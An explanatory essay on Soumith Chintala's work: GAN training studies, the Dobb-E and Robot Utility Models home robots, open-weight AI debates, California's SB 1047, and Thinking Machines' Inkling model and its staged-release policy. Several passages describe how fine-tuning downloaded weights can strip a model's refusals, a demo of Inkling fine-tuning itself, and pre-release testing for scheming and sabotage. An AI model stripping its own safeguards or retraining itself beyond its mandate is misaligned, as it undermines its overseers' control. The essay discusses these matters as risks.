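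Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 random variations on DCGAN, each with this method and with a standard GAN. They scored the results by how recognisable and varied the images were, and counted a score of 5 or more as a success. Both methods succeeded on 42 designs, and only the new method succeeded on another 147. No design succeeded only with the standard GAN. They acknowledge that they chose the set of designs to show where their method works. On the same design, image quality was about equal, and DCGAN trained faster.

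Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, were more sceptical. They gave seven kinds of GAN the same architecture and tried 100 settings of each on every dataset. With enough tuning, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the non-saturating original. These are the average scores of the best settings, where lower means closer to real images:

| Method | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
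|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein, clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

A Wasserstein version has the lowest score of all seven methods on every dataset, with a large lead on faces, so Wasserstein GANs did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. The study is evidence against the claim that they are easier to train, because every method was highly sensitive to its settings and good settings for the clipped version did not transfer well between datasets. But Lucic and colleagues used the same architecture for all the methods, so they did not test whether Wasserstein GANs work better than the others with unusual architectures, where the two earlier papers found the biggest gains.

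Chintala agrees with the sceptics about stability, saying he "gave up on GANs after failing to make them stable training algorithms." His list of talks includes the tutorial "How to Train a GAN", which he gave in 2016 and 2017, and a 2016 Berkeley lecture called "The Adversarial Networks Nonsense".

Diffusion models have since displaced GANs in most image generation. They start from noise and remove a little at each step. In training, the network gets a photograph with noise added and learns to predict the noise. That target is fixed, whereas a GAN's generator trains against a discriminator that keeps changing. A diffusion model usually runs its network many times per image and a GAN only once, so researchers still use discriminators to train faster diffusion models. Diffusion models already existed in 2015, when Denton and colleagues thought LAPGAN's pictures compared well with those of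 an early one.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Chintala worked on robotics while away from PyTorch between 2020 and 2022 and continued afterwards. He wants to build a household robot that helps with all kinds of chores. He also wants to build a world simulator in which the robot could try out several actions and choose the best, so that it can reason from little data. He has generative models in mind as one component. His main household systems with Pinto are simpler and copy what people do.

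*On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, 2023) describes Dobb-E, a system for teaching a robot new tasks in an unfamiliar home. A person demonstrates each task with the "Stick", a $25 reacher-grabber with an iPhone on a 3D-printed mount. The phone records video, depth and its own movement. The robot, a wheeled, one-armed Hello Robot Stretch, carries an iPhone in the same position on its wrist. The gripper looks the same in both phones' video, so recordings from the Stick can train the robot directly.

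The team and volunteers collected 13 hours of demonstrations, 5,620 in total, in 22 New York homes. The team used these to train a vision network without labels. For each new task, someone records 24 demonstrations, and the team fine-tunes the network to predict the person's next movement from the current image and depth. The prediction has seven numbers: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the grip. Chintala's figure of 20 minutes comes from the paper's summary, which lists five minutes of demonstrations and 15 of training, but the total in the paper's detailed account is about 30 minutes.

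In 10 other homes, the team tried 109 tasks ten times each, and the robot succeeded 81% of the time. It closed air fryers every time, but picking up an object and placing it elsewhere worked only 56% of the time. The robot never opened one shiny air fryer, partly because the handle had reflected a person during the demonstrations and now reflected the robot. In the same home, it failed all ten times to move an object between two identical shelves. It acted only on the current image, so it could not tell whether it had just picked the object up or was about to put it down. With a red book marking the destination, it succeeded seven times.

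The tasks were short, with demonstrations averaging under four seconds, and the team placed the robot in front of each one. In a lab test of a longer chore, putting a muffin in a toaster oven, the robot succeeded once in ten attempts. Teaching it also took practice, as the robot succeeded 10% and 0% of the time on two beginners' first tasks, but 70% and 90% on their second.

Dobb-E needs new demonstrations in every home. In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) removed that step by collecting far more data beforehand. They gathered about 1,000 demonstrations for most tasks, from about 40 places, and trained a separate model for each of five tasks: opening doors, opening drawers, picking up tissues, picking up paper bags and standing fallen objects upright. In 25 new settings, the models succeeded 90% of the time without further training.

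That figure includes retries. After each attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the camera images, and if it detected a failure, the robot reset itself and tried again, up to ten times. Without retries, the success rate was 74.4%. GPT-4o misclassified failures as successes in 4.8% of runs, about half of the remaining errors. The robot again started in front of the task, and the team left out round doorknobs because the gripper couldn't turn them.

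The later system's higher success rate, 90% against Dobb-E's 81%, does not make it better overall, because it covers five tasks, while Dobb-E tried 109 with one attempt per trial. A thousand demonstrations would be enough to teach Dobb-E one task in about 40 homes, so the later approach makes sense for chores that many households share. Variety in the training data also mattered more than volume. For standing objects upright, training on the same amount of data from only five or six places cut performance by 50%.

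Chintala is sixth of seven authors on the Dobb-E paper and eighth of ten on *Robot Utility Models*. NYU researchers are listed first on both. ML Anthology lists him in similar positions on papers about robotic touch and remote control. He was second of five authors on a 2023 study of navigation in real homes, a task that neither Dobb-E nor Robot Utility Models handles.

Other groups have moved on to longer chores. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a single model that controlled a robot as it moved around and tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside the model's training data. Chintala still lists robotics among his current work, alongside AI infrastructure, and has invested in 1X, which makes humanoid robots for the home.

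## Open AI, regulation and Thinking Machines Lab

Chintala has worked on open-source software for most of his career, and in 2024 and 2025 he publicly argued that AI models should be open too. He is now chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, which releases its models under conditions he did not mention in those years.

### Open weights and open source

Anyone can read and change PyTorch's code, but a trained language model is harder to make open in the same way. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights, the parameters set in training, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. A company that publishes the weights lets others run and fine-tune the model, but rebuilding it would also take the training code and data. Wampler notes in *AI in the Open* that developers usually withhold these.

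Inkling, the model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is a typical case. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to modify it and sell the result. But nobody could reassemble the training data from the company's description, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. It mentions only public internet content, public data repositories and some third-party datasets.

Chintala deliberately uses the term "open source" loosely. In Latent Space's March 2024 podcast interview *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust*, he said that with model weights "no one even knows what source means", and that by "open source" he meant "open". He cared about wide distribution, and said that a student in India neither understands the licence nor cares about it, as long as the model is available to use.

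### Access

Chintala bases his case for openness on his own education. For part of college, his only internet connection was a slow mobile one, and he credits his career to the knowledge that gradually became available for free. A student with no money cannot pay to use a closed model at any scale. On his website, he calls giving away technology and knowledge "one of the best ways to equal the playing field".

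Running a model with free weights still requires hardware. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, which take up 1,950 gigabytes at two bytes each, so just holding them in memory requires 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Even compressed to half a byte each, they need seven. The student would have to rent the hardware, although competition between hosts should keep the price down. Smaller models are more practical. In his talk *What does it take to build a personal, local, private AI Agent*, Chintala (2025) said that a model of about 20 billion parameters ran fast on a good home machine, while the full version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was extremely slow.

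Access also depends on who pays for training. Volunteers built the Linux kernel in their spare time, but Chintala told Latent Space that volunteers could not train a model and give it away as a large company does. He said Meta gave models away because slow progress in AI was holding back its products and the company did not need to own the advances. A company can stop releasing models if its interests change, as he said OpenAI did.

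The more serious problem is that open weights are equally available to people who want to cause harm. A closed provider can watch for suspicious requests, close an account or withdraw a model. The developer of an open model can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights, and those people can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to measure this risk for the company's own open model, gpt-oss. They trained it to be as capable as possible at biological threat tasks and hacking contests, then compared it with other models. Such a test estimates the worst case using the methods available at the time, but the weights stay in circulation as those methods improve.

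### Trust

In the Latent Space interview, Chintala answered safety arguments mostly by talking about trust. He thinks people's views depend on the society they grew up in. Those who could trust their government tend to favour closed models, he said, while those who saw corruption favour open ones. He is firmly in the second group, because he thinks closed AI concentrates power in two or three companies. He also considers Silicon Valley a bubble, where his friends discuss Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures for capturing a star's energy. He wants all humans to have access to AI and give feedback on it so that it reflects human values.

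This may explain why people disagree, but it does not show who is right. Someone who distrusts authority has equally good reason to fear a terrorist group with a model that can help design a pathogen and a few companies controlling AI. Which danger is greater depends on what the models can do, not on anyone's upbringing.

Open weights are also harder to trust than open code. Wampler points out that users can't inspect a model as they would source code, so they must rely on the builder's reputation and their own tests. Still, researchers with the weights can test far more than paying customers can. They can study the model's internal activity and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. LeCun and many others argued more generally in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

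The dispute intensified again in July 2026. In a letter led by Microsoft, 235 companies warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but added that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights.

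Chintala has a financial interest on both sides of this argument. He lists investments in Anthropic and in Together.ai, which hosts open models. He writes that he mostly invests when friends start companies, so these investments reveal little about his opinions.

### Shared improvements

He also expects open models to improve faster per dollar spent than closed ones. In the 2025 talk he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic each improve only their own models, while open developers build on one another's work. In his view, open projects start slowly because contributors are hard to coordinate, but become very hard to beat once they have enough contributors, as Linux did.

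One of his examples is LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Chintala thinks LoRA arose from the need to fine-tune open models, but Microsoft researchers published it in 2021 and tested it on GPT-3, a closed model. It later spread widely among users of open models.

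Inkling is better evidence for his argument. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that in the last phase of Inkling's training, the company used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI.

In 2024, Chintala thought that developers of open models lacked feedback from users. OpenAI could learn from its users' reactions, while people used open models through scattered apps that often had no feedback button. He guessed that open models together were used almost as much as GPT, but that less than 1% of this use produced feedback for their developers. He proposed a central "sinkhole" for feedback, perhaps funded by a company such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Apps would send it pieces of text marked positive or negative, and researchers would filter out spam and hidden advertising.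 One of the interviewers objected that Open Assistant, an earlier project, had collected feedback on its own website and attracted unrepresentative users. Chintala suggested collecting it from the hundred most popular apps instead.

Chintala thought a public pool of feedback would give open models a real chance against OpenAI, but not against Google, which has Android, Chrome and Gmail. However, closed companies could learn from the pool too. The pool would also miss private conversations, which, he argued a year later, people should keep on their own machines.

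Open models can improve faster per dollar and still trail closed ones if closed companies spend much more. Thinking Machines says in *Inkling* (2026) that its model is not the strongest available, open or closed. It cites a leaderboard on which people compare AI-built web apps without knowing which model made them. Inkling scored 1,257, behind the open-weight GLM 5.2 at 1,275 and the closed Claude Sonnet 5 at 1,333.

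### California's SB 1047

In July 2024 Chintala gave a keynote, *Unapologetically Open Science*, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In the abstract (Chintala, 2024), he called the turn towards closed AI over the previous five years "alarming for scientific progress". He blamed energy and resources, pressure from investors, geopolitics and changes in how people treat intellectual property. The abstract does not mention regulation, although California was then debating a bill that many open-source developers considered a serious threat.

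State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 had passed the state Senate in May by 32 votes to 1. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. The July version, as described in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". It also required annual audits and made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

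Few open-source developers could spend $100 million on a model, but many built on models from companies that could. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* warned that the bill might discourage Meta from publishing its large models. Meta could test its own version of a model but could not control what others did with the weights, and critics feared it would be liable for their changes. In R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, a coalition of opponents predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. Mozilla (2024), writing with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, supported the aim of responsible AI but wanted changes to the bill to protect open-source work.

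The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, which is impossible once copies are on other people's computers. Wiener amended it so that this requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he told critics that the bill was aimed only at the "absolute largest models". He also argued that the state could sue only if a catastrophe followed after a developer had skipped the safety evaluation or failed to reduce the risk. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill, said most companies were already doing such tests.

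The liability dispute is about what counts as reducing the risk of a model that anyone can alter. If a few hours of fine-tuning can undo the safeguards, a careful developer may have to withhold the weights. That is a real restriction on openness, even under a bill that Wiener called "light touch", though supporters could reply that it is the right result for a model capable of mass harm.

In August the legislature dropped the perjury penalty and replaced the stricter standard with a duty to take "reasonable care". *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, notes that Anthropic, which had been wary of the bill, now thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Senator Scott Wiener had offered that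 limit as reassurance. His narrower bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

Chintala appears to have made no public statement on SB 1047. The *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto it has 228 signatories, including LeCun. Chintala did not sign it, though the similarly named Sumith Kulal of Black Forest Labs did. Given his other views, Chintala probably disliked the bill, but this is a guess.

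### Personal agents

His most detailed comments on safety concern AI agents, which he defines as systems that can act in the world. A personal agent needs access to almost everything in its user's life. In the 2025 talk he imagined asking one whether a prescription had been renewed. The agent checks his email, WhatsApp and calendar and answers no, because the pharmacy's text went to iMessage, which it can't access. If users have to check every answer, the agent is useless.

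He argued that an agent with that much access should run on a machine its owner controls. People trust email providers because they understand what an email service does, but an agent can do many things its user doesn't expect. A company running the agent might steer purchases towards shops that pay it a commission, or have to log users' private questions. Wearable devices lack the battery life and Apple restricts background programs on phones, so he suggested a Mac mini left running at home.

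Running an agent locally protects its owner from the provider, but not from the agent's mistakes. Chintala gives the example of an agent that buys a Tesla when he asks it to reorder laundry detergent. He called for better classifiers to detect such "catastrophic actions" before the agent takes them. These actions are hard to detect because they are rare. If one in 1,000 actions is catastrophic, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about ten false alarms for each real one, and users may start to ignore the alarms.

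In the talk, he suggested that the agent should "maybe" notify the user instead of going ahead. AI Engineer, which organised the event, summarises this more firmly, as a requirement to ask for human approval.

### Tinker and Inkling

Chintala joined Thinking Machines Lab in November 2025, after leaving Meta. On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that Chintala would replace Barret Zoph, a departing co-founder, as chief technology officer. Zoph went to OpenAI with two colleagues, including Luke Metz, Chintala's co-author on DCGAN.

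The company's first product was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Customers write the training program and supply the examples, and Thinking Machines runs the model on its own GPUs. *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights*, from the investor-research site Sacra, reports that the company charges per million tokens and lets customers download the tuned weights. Free models bring in customers for the paid service, so Thinking Machines, like Meta, has a commercial reason to support openness.

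Inkling followed on 15 July 2026. It accepts text, images and audio, and Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens, including video. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. About 4% of its parameters, 41 billion of 975 billion, are active for each token. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the router may send the next token to different experts.

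In one demonstration, the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e", which instructions alone could not reliably achieve. The model wrote a test and training examples, ran the job on Tinker and loaded its new weights. Someone could use the same steps to remove a model's refusals. The company might notice this on Tinker, but it cannot when people fine-tune downloaded weights on their own machines.

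### The argument for staged release

Two weeks later Thinking Machines set out its policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company argues that open models keep expertise from concentrating in a few laboratories, but that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward". Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Such a model could help defenders repair software, but also help attackers break into systems not yet repaired.

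Safety therefore depends on society's defences as well as on the model. The company proposes to widen access in stages, for example through a monitored online service, fine-tuning on its own machines or early access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model too dangerous to release today might become safe enough once defenders have had time to prepare. The stages also have to move quickly, or defenders will practise on outdated models.

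Thinking Machines also wants to find out whether developers can keep dangerous specialist knowledge out of a model, for instance by filtering its training data. This would be harder to bypass than training the model to refuse, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and the lighter Inkling-Small for weapons, hacking and other misuse, including with harmful requests in 17 languages. It also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking risks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

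That is a sensible test for a single release, but it can fail over a series. If each new model adds 5% to the risk from the one before, which might seem too little to matter, ten releases raise it by 63%. The company accepts that staying behind the most dangerous models is not enough, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

The company did not stage Inkling's release as it recommends, because it published the full weights on the day the model reached Tinker. It followed its recommendation more closely with Inkling-Small, which it previewed that day, publishing the weights after further testing, by the end of July.

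Chintala in his 2024 interview and the company in its policy both express a fear of concentrated power, but they treat openness differently. He said that open source would "definitely" lead to better outcomes for society, while the company makes each release depend on evidence. Under monitored access and vetting, the developer also decides who may use a model, and the student in India would probably be among the last to get it. This difference does not prove that he has changed his mind, because the policy is a company text without his name on it, and the models of March 2024 could not do what Mythos Preview did two years later. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist signed a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, but it does not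 mention Chintala.
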